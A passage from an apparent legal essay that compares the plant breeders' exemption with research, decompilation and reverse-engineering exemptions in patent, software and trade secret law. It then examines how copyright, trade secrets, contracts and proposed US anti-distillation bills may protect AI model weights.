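Cooley warns that the 2023 notes blur the line between an essentially derived variety and one a breeder can sell under the exemption. If courts and legislatures adopt UPOV's interpretation, the exemption could narrow significantly, especially for breeders who edit or genetically modify a single existing variety.

The concern is well founded. When a variety has one parent, nearly every inherited difference between the two comes from the act of derivation. If the law excuses all such differences, almost none are left for the conformity requirement to apply to. Asda's lawyers made this argument to the English court, adding that excusing them all would leave the phrase "essential characteristics" with no purpose.

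Many breeders of flowers and fruit want that result. In the 2020 article, Edgar Krieger, secretary general of their international association, CIOPORA, and his co-authors argue that varieties produced directly by new techniques such as gene editing should always count as essentially derived in these crops. They were criticising the 2017 notes, but their argument also supports the 2023 ones. They say the typical essentially derived variety is a flower mutant with a new colour, and colour may be its most important characteristic. If a change in an essential characteristic were enough to stop a variety from counting as essentially derived, the rule would exclude the mutants that prompted flower breeders to ask for protection.

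Krieger and colleagues also think it unfair for the original breeder to earn nothing from a variety whose genome comes almost entirely from hers, especially if a patent on the new technique lets its owner exclude her. They add that the rule restricts only the sale of the new variety and does not affect access to breeding material. Nadorcott's owner made a similar point about incentives after losing in 2026, saying that the court's narrow interpretation "discourages investment in plant innovation".

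The argument from colour mutants is strong, because flower breeders pressed for the rule with mutants in mind. But Guiard said the original worry was about changes that mattered little to a variety's value, and making a mandarin seedless without nets is not a minor change. The history therefore supports a claim over trivial mutants more clearly than a claim over valuable ones.

The International Seed Federation, which represents seed companies, also disagrees with CIOPORA. In 2012 it told UPOV that an essentially derived variety should differ from the initial one in only one or very few characteristics. Flower and fruit breeders want a broader rule, perhaps because growers propagate these plants from cuttings and grafts, so a single mutant can go straight to market.

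Under the 2023 notes, a breeder who crosses two different varieties in the ordinary way and selects among the offspring can still usually sell the result without consent. CIOPORA has argued for a broader rule, which Overdijk points out would also cover some crosses. A company can edit a few genes in another breeder's variety without consent, but on a broad reading it would need a licence before it could earn money from the result.

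## Comparable exemptions in patent, software and trade secret law

Patent, software and trade secret law also let people do some work with protected things without the owner's consent. Some of these exemptions may already apply to AI models, depending on which rights cover a model. Some cover only study, while others also cover developing a new product, and some of those let the developer sell it. In some fields the owner can remove the exemption by contract, which would matter for AI because customers can use closed models only by accepting the owner's terms.

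### Experiments on patented inventions

A patent gives its owner control over making, using and selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. A researcher can therefore infringe a patent without selling anything. American and European law both excuse some research, but the American defence is so narrow that almost no working scientist can rely on it.

In 1989 the physicist John Madey moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke University. He owned two patents that covered some of its equipment. Duke removed him as director in 1997 and he resigned the next year, but the university kept using the equipment. Madey sued, and a district court accepted Duke's defence that its use was experimental and non-profit.

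Madey won his appeal on this point in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that the defence covers only acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". It does not cover anything that furthers the user's "legitimate business", even without a commercial aim. A university's business includes teaching and research, and the court observed that research projects also help it attract grants, staff and students. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Duke was liable, but it put the burden of proving the defence on Duke.

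On this reasoning, the defence does not cover research that a professional researcher does as part of her job. After the same court ruled against a company developing a generic drug, Congress passed a separate exception for companies that use a patented invention to prepare an application for drug approval, but it did not widen the general defence.

European law is more generous. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, hears patent cases for 18 EU countries. Article 27(b) of its treaty, reproduced in the EPO's *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, exempts acts done for "experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". According to Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, the act must both be experimental and relate to the invention itself.

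The article does not exclude researchers who hope to make money. In the 1990s Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed clinical trials of patented drugs under a similar national rule, even though the companies running them had commercial aims. But according to Bird & Bird, the UK Court of Appeal has suggested that a company is not experimenting if it only wants to show a third party that a product works.

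The requirement that the experiment relate to the invention distinguishes research on an invention from research that only uses it as a tool. Under the European rule, Duke could have tested Madey's patented electron gun to find out how it worked or how to improve it, but it probably could not have used his laser to study something else. The exemption also does not cover sales, so a physicist who designed a better electron gun would still need a licence from Madey to sell it if it used his patented invention.

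### The limited breeders' exemption in patent law

The research exemption rarely helps plant breeders. A breeder who crosses a lettuce carrying a patented resistance gene into her own lettuce usually wants the gene's known effect and is not studying the gene. Article 27(c) of the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court therefore adds an exemption for using biological material "for the purpose of breeding, or discovering and developing other plant varieties".

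Lawyers call this a limited breeders' exemption because it does not cover selling the new variety. Euroseeds (2025), the European seed industry's association, says its members understand the rule to mean that a breeder can breed from any legally available variety, including a competitor's commercial one, even if it contains a patented trait. If the new variety still has the trait, she needs a licence to sell it until the patent expires. If she has bred the trait out, the patent does not prevent her from selling it.

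Suppose the lettuce breeder crosses her rival's resistant variety with several of her own and selects for ten years. Her new lettuce looks and tastes nothing like the rival's and keeps hardly any of its genome, but it still has the patented gene. She would almost certainly be free to sell it under plant variety law, but she would need a licence under patent law. If she had instead kept nearly all of the rival's variety and replaced only the patented gene, the patent would no longer be an obstacle, but the new lettuce might count as essentially derived. The patent test is therefore quite different from the plant variety test, and it is easier to apply because a laboratory can look for a particular gene more easily than a court can identify a variety's essential characteristics.

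It is less clear where breeding ends. Before selling a new variety, a company has to multiply the seed in large quantities and check its quality. Euroseeds regards these steps as pre-commercial activity outside the exemption, so the company may need a licence for them if the variety contains the patented trait.

Breeders also use genetic markers, short DNA sequences that show whether a plant has inherited a trait, and some of these markers are patented. Euroseeds thinks breeders should be free to use patented markers to select plants while creating a new variety. The purpose of the exemption supports this view, but its wording supports it less clearly, because it covers the use of "biological material" and a patented method of selecting plants is a process. An AI exemption could raise the same issue if a developer needed a protected tool, as well as the protected model, to make a follow-on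 model.

The EU's main law on biotechnology patents, Directive 98/44, has no breeders' exemption, so whether breeders have one depends on national law. By January 2025, Euroseeds had found an exemption in the patent laws of at least ten EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. It found none in Spain, Hungary, Bulgaria or Estonia, although Bulgaria and Estonia had joined the Unified Patent Court. Outside the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have an exemption. US patent law does not, so a cross allowed by the research exemption in US plant variety law can still infringe a patent on a parent plant's trait.

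In the EU, a breeder who cannot get a patent licence can apply for a compulsory one under Directive 98/44 if she cannot exploit her variety without infringing the patent. She must pay for the licence and show that the variety is a significant technical advance of considerable economic interest, which is hard to do for an ordinary improvement.

### The "full" exemption and the EU's 2026 regulation

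The limited exemption became a political issue when the EU reconsidered its rules on gene-edited plants. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed treating many of these plants like conventionally bred ones, which would free them from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms. The proposal did not deal with patents. Smaller breeders feared that gene editing would spread patented traits through the varieties they used for breeding.

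In its amendments to the proposal, the European Parliament (2024) proposed banning patents on gene-edited plants, arguing that patent law lacked "a full breeder's exemption". It also wanted to further limit the effects of patents already granted or pending. The Parliament wanted to remove the patents so that breeders could rely on the exemption in plant variety law, rather than keep the patents and add a full exemption to patent law.

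Axel Metzger, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, proposed keeping the patents and widening the exemption. Under a full exemption, the lettuce breeder could sell her new variety with the patented gene still in it. In *(Full) Breeder's exemption and other restrictions of the patent scope of protection*, a presentation to a workshop in Brussels, Metzger (2025) argued that the limited exemption leaves breeders dependent on patent owners. He considered a full exemption milder than a ban because biotechnology companies could still use their patents against identical copying and to attract investors. A full exemption would also be easier to enact, because the EU could do it by amending Directive 98/44, whereas a ban would be ineffective without a change to the European Patent Convention, a separate treaty.

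*Patenting of Plants and Exceptions to Exclusive Rights* (2021) reverses this order of preference for developing countries. It recommends that they exclude plants from patent protection altogether, and treats exceptions as the fallback for countries that do grant such patents.

Metzger's compromise would cost patent owners more than the word "milder" suggests. A company that develops a resistance gene may earn most of its income by licensing it to other breeders. If those breeders could cross the gene into their own varieties and sell them without paying, the patent would protect little beyond the company's own varieties, which plant variety rights already cover. The limited exemption, by contrast, favours patent owners too much, because a breeder can spend ten years on a variety that is almost entirely her own work and then be unable to sell it if the owner of one gene refuses a licence.

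The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, did not accept the patent ban. Its *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) describes the compromise it negotiated with the Parliament, including "safeguards" for breeders' access to patented material. In April 2026 the Socialists and Democrats group tried to restore the ban through the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2026). The group also proposed that patents should not cover plants with the same traits if breeders had obtained them independently by conventional breeding.

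Bosse (2026), in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*, reports that the late patent amendments voted on 17 June fell short of the absolute majority they needed. The Parliament then approved the compromise text, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

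The regulation does not change patent law. García Vidal and Amils Arnal (2026), in *NGT plant patenting*, explain that a company seeking the lighter treatment for a gene-edited plant must disclose any relevant patents it knows of and indicate whether the patent holder is willing to license on fair and reasonable terms. Nobody verifies these statements. The Commission will oversee the drafting of a voluntary code of conduct on licensing and set up an expert group on the effects of patents.

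The regulation addresses the breeders' exemption only in a recital, a statement in its preamble that creates no duty. Recital 62, as quoted in Meshaka (2026), *Patents on GMOs/NGTs raise issues that the EU may refuse to address*, urges all member states to add a "corresponding limitation to patent rights" to their national laws. That limitation is the one in Article 27(c), so even a country that followed the advice would adopt only the limited exemption.

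Whether that is enough is disputed. Meshaka, writing for the campaigning outlet Inf'OGM, cites a study by the consultancy Technopolis for the Commission. The study found that overlapping patents would probably make it impracticable for breeders to obtain every licence they need. Meshaka describes the study as favourable to patents in general, which gives this finding more weight. If the finding is right, breeders may be free to create varieties that they have no realistic prospect of selling. The Commission must assess the effect of patents within a year of the regulation's entry into force and, if it finds significant barriers, propose legislation where appropriate. If it does not, Bosse notes, it must carry out another assessment after four to six years.

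### Studying and decompiling software

Copyright protects the code of a computer program but not the ideas behind it. Software companies usually sell programs as machine code, which people can run but cannot easily read. To make this code readable, a programmer has to copy and translate it, and copyright normally reserves both acts to the owner. Without an exception, the owner could use copyright in the code to hide ideas that copyright does not protect.

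The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC*, the Software Directive, has separate exceptions for watching a program run and for decompiling its code. Article 5(3) lets anyone with a right to use a program observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to do. They do not need to have a particular product in mind.

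The Court of Justice of the EU considered this exception in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012). World Programming (WPL) had bought licences for a teaching edition of SAS Institute's statistical software, studied how it behaved, and written a competing program that could run customers' existing SAS scripts. It had not seen SAS's source code or decompiled the program. The court held that copyright in a program does not protect its functions or its programming language. It also held that a licensee who is entitled to run a program can study it under Article 5(3), even for a purpose outside the licence, provided the licensee does not infringe the owner's exclusive rights. WPL could therefore use what it learned to compete with SAS, as long as it did not copy protected expression.

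Decompilation shows a competitor much more of the program, and the directive restricts it more tightly. Under Article 6, a developer can copy and translate code without consent only if this is "indispensable" for making an independently created program work with others. She must have a right to use the program or be acting for someone who does. The information she needs must not already be readily available to her, and she can decompile only the parts necessary to get it.

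Article 6 also limits what the developer can do with the information afterwards. She can use it only for interoperability, and can pass it to others only if interoperability requires it. She cannot use it to develop or market a program whose expression is substantially similar to the original's. A company could decompile a word processor to learn how to open its files, and then sell a rival word processor that opens them, but it could not decompile the program to find out why its spelling checker was so fast. In this respect Article 6 is much narrower than the breeders' exemption, which applies regardless of why a breeder wants a new variety or which features of the old one she hopes to use.

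The directive limits contracts more strictly than the plant and patent rules do. Article 8 voids any contract term contrary to Article 6, or to the exceptions for backup copies and for observing and testing a program. This protection does not extend to Article 5(1), which lets a lawful buyer copy or alter a program where this is necessary to use it or correct errors, but only "in the absence of specific contractual provisions".

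Neither UPOV Act nor Article 27 of the EPO's patent text has an equivalent of Article 8 of the Software Directive. However, Article 27(k) extends the freedoms in Articles 5 and 6 of the Directive to patents, so a patent owner cannot block decompilation that copyright law permits. Without a rule like Article 8, providers could exclude an AI exemption in their standard terms.

American law reached a similar result on decompilation through fair use, a flexible defence to copyright infringement. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console. It had considered taking a licence, but Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Accolade instead bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, disassembled their code, and compared the results to find out what a game needed to run on the console. Its engineers recorded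 these requirements in a manual, which Accolade used to make its own games.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that Accolade had copied Sega's code while studying it, but held that disassembly is fair use where it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and there is a legitimate reason for seeking them. Accolade's commercial aim did not rule out fair use, and the court gave weight to the increase in independently designed games for the console that Accolade's work had brought about. Accolade could develop and sell these games even though they competed with Sega's own.

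A contract can remove the freedom to reverse engineer software much more easily in the United States than in Europe. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a licence term that banned reverse engineering, holding over one judge's dissent that copyright law did not override the parties' agreement. SAS also sued WPL in the United States over its licence terms, which banned reverse engineering and restricted the teaching edition to non-production use. In 2017 an appeals court upheld WPL's liability and an award of about $79 million. WPL's study of the same program was lawful in Europe, and the outcomes differed largely because the two legal systems treat contracts differently.

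### Reverse engineering a trade secret

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits theft and breaches of confidence, but does not give the company an exclusive right to the information. A rival can use the same information if they discover it independently or work it out from a product they bought (reverse engineering).

Article 3 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, makes it lawful to acquire a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product. The product must be available to the public, or lawfully held by someone with no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" it prohibits, and state laws generally do the same.

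The American case *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982) shows how far this goes. The Chicago Lock Company kept secret the codes that linked its locks' serial numbers to their keys. Two locksmiths published a book of codes that they and others had worked out by picking customers' locks. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the locksmiths. Buyers owed the company no duty of secrecy, so they could examine their own locks or have a locksmith do it.

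In principle, someone who lawfully reverse engineers a trade secret can sell a product identical to the original unless a patent, copyright or some other right prevents it. A breeder has less freedom in this respect, since she cannot sell an unchanged variety under the breeders' exemption and may need consent to sell one that has changed only slightly. But trade secret law does not require the owner to make the secret discoverable, and a competitor may learn nothing useful from the product if the secret is well hidden.

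Contracts can take away much of this freedom. The Trade Secrets Directive's preamble accepts reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but adds that other laws may limit such agreements, as Article 8 of the Software Directive does. The rule for other products is less certain. Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive expressly applies its condition about legal duties only to products in someone's lawful possession, not to those available to the public. A buyer could therefore argue that no contract makes it unlawful to acquire a secret by studying a product on open sale. The buyer might still be liable for using the secret, because Article 4 prohibits use that breaches a contractual duty.

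American courts often enforce contract clauses that forbid reverse engineering, as *Bowers* shows. It is less clear whether breaking such a clause is also trade secret misappropriation, which would expose the buyer to additional remedies. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that it was not misappropriation under that state's law. A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so a competitor who obtains the product lawfully without accepting the clause may still be free to take it apart.

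The table compares these rules with the plant breeders' exemption. Other rights may still restrict a sale that the exemption itself allows.

| Exemption | What it permits | Can the developer sell the result? | Can a contract remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant breeders' exemption | Breeding other varieties | Usually, but not if the variety is essentially derived or needs repeated use of the original | UPOV Acts have no rule against it |
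| US experimental-use defence (patents) | Study out of pure curiosity | No | No specific rule against it |
| European research exemption (patents) | Experiments on the invention | Only if the product does not use the invention | Article 27 has no rule against it |
| Limited breeders' exemption (patents) | Breeding other varieties | Only without the patented trait, or after the patent expires | Article 27 has no rule against it |
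| EU software: observation | Studying a program while running it | Yes, without copying protected expression | No |
| EU software: decompilation | Obtaining information needed for interoperability | Yes, if the program's expression is not substantially similar | No |
| US software: fair use | Disassembly to reach unprotected elements, if there is no other way | Yes, without copying protected expression | Often |
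| Trade secrets, EU and US | Reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product | Yes, even if it is identical | Often, though the EU position is uncertain for products on open sale |

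## What protects an AI model today

A wheat breeder knows that, without the exemption, she would infringe a registered, fixed-term right in a named variety. A developer who wants to build on a rival's model first has to find out whether the rival holds any right that could be infringed. That depends on the country, on whether the rival has published the weights, and very often on whether the developer agreed to the rival's terms.

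### Copyright in the weights

Copyright seems the natural candidate for protecting a model, since it arises without registration, lasts for decades and already covers software. US law defines a computer program as a set of "statements or instructions" that a computer uses to bring about a certain result. Weights fit this definition fairly well, since the computer multiplies its input by them, layer after layer, to arrive at an answer. People also shape the weights when they pick the training data, design the network, choose when to stop training and grade the model's draft answers. A lab could argue that the weights express these decisions, much as a photograph expresses the photographer's choices.

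Training sets a model's weights automatically. Nobody at the lab chooses their individual values, and an engineer could not explain why one weight is 0.013 and its neighbour is −0.2. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. The applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, which no lab would do for its weights, so the ruling doesn't settle whether weights can be copyrighted. A lab would still have to show human creativity in the weights themselves. The cost of training would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone earns no copyright.

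British law is more favourable to labs on authorship, because section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. But the government has consulted on repealing the provision, and it is unclear how a work without a human author could meet the separate requirement of originality.

The other objection to copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright does not extend to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however original. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, describe weights as in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. This is probably the stronger objection, because more human involvement would not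 overcome it. An engineer who set every weight by hand would still choose the values that made the model work best.

All software is functional, but copyright still protects code because a programmer can usually write the same routine in several ways, and the choice among them is protected. A lab can cite this when told that model weights are merely functional, but nobody chooses a set of weights for its expression, even though many different sets can produce the same behaviour.

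If a lab established that model weights count as a computer program in the European Union, the Software Directive's freedom to observe and study programs could apply to them, along with its rule that contracts cannot remove that freedom. The lab might therefore regret winning the argument.

Other people may also have copyright in what the weights contain. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. In the same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. If the Munich court is right, a developer who copies a model's weights may face claims from songwriters as well as the lab, and an exemption from the lab's rights would not protect the developer from the songwriters'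 claims.

### The EU database right

EU Directive 96/9/EC, adopted in 1996, lets anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years. The right does not require any creativity. A temporary right based on investment would suit AI labs fairly well.

Weights probably do not qualify as a database under the Directive, which defines one as a collection of independent items that are "individually accessible". A single weight means nothing without the others, unlike an address in a directory, which a user can look up on its own.

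The investment must also be of the right kind. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that money spent creating data does not count, so the Board could not rely on the cost of drawing up its lists of races and runners. A lab seems to create its weights in the same sense. It could answer that it discovers patterns already in the data during training, and so "obtains" them. Even if that argument succeeded, the weights would still not be individually accessible.

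Most of the leading labs face a further obstacle because the Directive reserves the right for makers based in the EU. A European lab's training data might well qualify as a database, but a competitor who builds on the finished model usually doesn't see that data.

### Patents on methods and designs

Labs can patent training methods and network designs. Google, for example, has obtained US patents on an attention-based network of the kind behind today's language models and on a method of distillation. A developer would need a licence to use a patented method even if she never used Google's weights.

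Such patents are vulnerable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit invalidated several patents on applying ordinary machine learning to television schedules and event planning without improving the machine learning itself. Under the European Patent Convention, a mathematical method is not patentable as such, and the applicant must show that it serves a technical purpose. A real advance in training could meet either test.

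Even a valid patent on a training method would not clearly cover the weights the method produces. US law restricts the import and sale of products made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited this rule to physical goods and excluded information. A file of weights looks much more like information than a physical good. Patent applicants must also publish how their invention works, which is a serious drawback for a company that relies mainly on secrecy.

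### Trade secrets

Trade secret law gives closed labs their firmest protection, and it applies whether or not the weights have an author. A closed model's weights are valuable because others do not have them, and labs guard them carefully. An employee who stole a copy would be liable in the United States and the EU, as would a competitor who used it knowing it was stolen.

Trade secret protection ends once the secret becomes public. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta then made a copyright claim, asking the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked files, but no court ruled on the claim. An owner who deliberately publishes a model's weights has no trade secret in them.

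It is less clear whether trade secret law protects a closed model against the lab's own customers. Customers never see the weights, the lab sends them the answers on purpose, and the law permits reverse engineering. The lab's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a website that gave free life insurance quotes from a secret database of premiums, and its competitors used a program to collect more than 40 million quotes in a few days. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though any visitor could look up a single quote. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitors were liable.

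Compulife's competitors rebuilt part of its database, one premium at a time. Someone who collects millions of a model's answers and trains a student model on them ends up with different weights. A lab that claimed the two cases were the same would have to argue that its model's capabilities are a secret, although it sells the use of them to anyone who pays.

### A Chinese court protects copied parameters

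The clearest ruling on copied weights comes from China. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that redrew users' faces as manga characters in real time. It had trained the model behind the effect on its own artists' drawings, paired with pictures of real people. Seven weeks later Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

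The Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided the appeal in Douyin's favour on 31 March 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the court protected the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model under Article 2, the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and not under copyright. The judges found the two models nearly identical, including in the data of their convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns.

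According to the National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the judges also considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model and whether it had evidence of developing its own. They concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly. This saved Yiruike the cost of drawing training data and training a model, and its effect competed with Douyin's for the same users. The Supreme People's Court later published the decision as a "typical case", which Chinese courts use as a guide.

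This approach protects the investment without treating the weights as a novel or a list, but its limits are unclear. Article 2 has no register of protected models, no fixed term and nothing like the breeders' exemption. The ruling relied heavily on direct copying and on what the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) calls "substantive substitution". A developer who started from Douyin's parameters, retrained them at great expense and sold the result to hospitals could argue that she had neither saved much effort nor taken any of Douyin's users, and the Beijing judges did not have to decide such a case.

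### What the terms forbid

Since the property rights are so uncertain, labs rely on contracts. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, which are typical for a closed model, forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also make the customer the owner of the output and transfer OpenAI's rights in it, "if any", to the customer.

The licences for open-weight models are more varied. Meta's licence for Llama 2 (2023) banned using the model or its output to improve other large language models. Its licence for Llama 4 (2025) allows this, but a developer who distributes the new model must start its name with "Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allowed distillation.

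Labs can use contracts to forbid things that no intellectual property right covers, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. In the Vicuna example, OpenAI might have had a claim against a user who broke its terms by posting conversations on ShareGPT, but it would have had trouble suing someone who found the posts and had never opened an OpenAI account.

### Henderson and Lemley's objection

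Henderson and Lemley doubt that these terms would be enforceable even against people who accepted them. A licence is an owner's promise not to enforce a right as long as the other party keeps to certain conditions. If the lab has no copyright in its weights or in the model's answers, it is not clear what it is licensing. A customer who breaks the conditions then infringes nothing, and the lab has only an ordinary claim for breach of contract.

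Copyright owners can obtain injunctions fairly easily and can claim against people with whom they have no contract. In many US cases they can also claim damages set by statute. A lab suing for breach of contract would usually have to prove what the breach cost it, and it is hard to estimate the value of customers lost to a model trained partly on the answers of the lab's own model.

When they published their article in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They took this as a sign that the labs themselves had doubts about the terms. That inference is reasonable but weak, because labs may have other reasons to avoid a lawsuit. For example, those accused of training on other people's work without permission may not want to argue in court that others cannot train on theirs.

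Henderson and Lemley think other federal laws would give a lab only limited help. These include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. They also expect terms that ban competition to fare worse in court than terms that ban harmful uses, such as disinformation. They accept that weak terms leave labs with fewer tools against misuse, but think that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses to forbid.

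### Copyright preemption and X Corp. v. Bright Data

Their argument also has a step specific to federal systems. In the United States, the states make contract law and Congress makes copyright law. When the two conflict, federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption.

Federal copyright law can preempt state-law claims in two ways. Express preemption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which abolishes state-law rights "equivalent to" copyright in works of the kind that copyright covers. Courts usually test equivalence by asking whether the state claim requires an extra element beyond copying. Conflict preemption applies where a state-law claim would obstruct Congress's goals, even if section 301 does not reach the claim.

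*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is the most useful case for somebody accused of breaking an AI company's terms. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them, which X's terms forbade. X's users kept the copyright in their posts and gave X a non-exclusive licence, so X could not sue for copyright infringement. It sued for breach of contract and on other state-law grounds instead.

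Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint. He reasoned that X wanted a copyright owner's power to decide who could copy the posts and to charge for it, although Congress had given that power to the users. X's terms would also have stopped people from copying facts and other material that copyright leaves free, and from making fair use of the rest. He concluded that X was trying to set up a private copyright system that competed with the one Congress had enacted, and that conflict preemption prevented this.

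AI output is a close parallel. A lab that assigns its rights in the answers to the customer, but forbids the customer to train a competing model on them, controls text it does not own. Often nobody owns the text, because no human wrote it. By Alsup's reasoning, the lab would be using state contract law to restrict material that copyright law leaves free for everyone to use.

The judge dealt separately with X's complaint that Bright Data had improperly accessed its servers. He rejected that claim because X had not plausibly alleged harm to the servers, not because of preemption. A lab that sued over fake accounts or overloaded servers would therefore have a stronger case than one that sued over the use of its model's answers.

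### The case for enforcing the terms

*X Corp.* is a single trial judge's decision and does not bind other courts. The leading case on the other side, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), comes from a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit. ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining some 3,000 telephone directories into a database and sold it on disc. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version and resold the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use.

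The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook explained that a copyright is a right against the world, whereas a contract generally affects only its parties. A stranger who found the disc in the street could have copied the listings freely. Easterbrook concluded that, because of this difference, section 301 did not displace the contract.

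This reasoning strongly favours labs. A customer of a closed model has an account and has accepted the terms, and the lab could have refused to sell them the service. A promise not to build a competing model also differs from a promise not to copy. Copyright gives nobody the exclusive right to learn from a text or to compete with its source, so a court could find the extra element it needs in the promise not to build a competing model.

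The appeals courts disagree. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced a website's contract claim against Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. The website did not own the lyrics, and its terms did little more than forbid copying. A ban on training competing models goes further, so *Genius* is a weaker precedent against labs than *X Corp.* Under current case law, a lab would have a decent chance of enforcing its terms against its own customer in the Seventh Circuit, but a much less certain one in California, where most of the labs are.

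European law takes almost the opposite position from Alsup's. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a website had taken Ryanair's flight data in breach of the airline's terms. The Database Directive gives lawful users some freedoms that contracts cannot remove, but the Court of Justice held that these freedoms apply only to databases that the Directive protects. If Ryanair had no right in its data, the Directive did not limit its contracts. A European AI lab may therefore be able to restrict its customers more tightly because it lacks the database right. National contract law and competition law still apply, but a developer could not rely on the absence of a property right as she might in California.

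### US bills on model extraction

The US government now treats some breaches of these terms as a national security issue. American officials and labs have accused Chinese companies of running large distillation campaigns through false accounts. Maldonado (2026) reports in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that a White House memorandum, NSTM-4, designated such foreign campaigns a threat. Two bills would add public sanctions.

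Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House in April 2026. Its Senate counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252), or BLADE Act, protects only closed models. The owner must have kept the weights or similar technical information private, and must set terms of use and provide access through an interface it controls.

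The BLADE Act defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The extraction counts only if the attacker also gets around the owner's access controls or geographic limits, uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model.

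Because any one condition is enough, a customer who breaches the owner's terms can count as an attacker. Suppose a company in Lyon opens an account in its own name, pays its bills, and uses 5,000 answers to improve a model that reads medical records. If the terms forbid using answers to improve any other model, the company has carried out a model extraction attack under the bill's definition, even though it deceived nobody. The bill's title refers to "large-scale" efforts, but the definition sets no minimum size. The volume of queries matters only as evidence of their purpose.

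The sanctions apply only to foreign persons. A foreign company is a "person of concern" if it is based in China, Russia or another designated country, or works under the direction of a company based there. The definition also includes any foreign person that carries out or attempts an attack, so the company in Lyon would qualify. A company organised in Ohio that did the same would not, and neither would a Chinese citizen working in Boston, because the bill treats everyone located in the United States as a US person. Only a US person can be the "owner" of a protected model, so the bill would not help a French lab if somebody in China extracted its model.

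The definition of an owner also avoids the debate over copyright. Anyone who holds contractual rights that restrict access to the model qualifies, with or without intellectual property. Congress would therefore not have to decide whether weights have an author. It could use public sanctions to back whatever restrictions the lab had written into its contracts.

Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to assess who has carried out distillation attacks, and would publish the names of those it identified. It would then have to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The President would have to block their property in the United States, unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation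 Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as authorising sanctions, but the text requires them.

The House text is milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is the version that Huizenga offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It defines an attack in nearly the same way, but officials would vote on whether to add a company to the Entity List, and the President "may" block its property.

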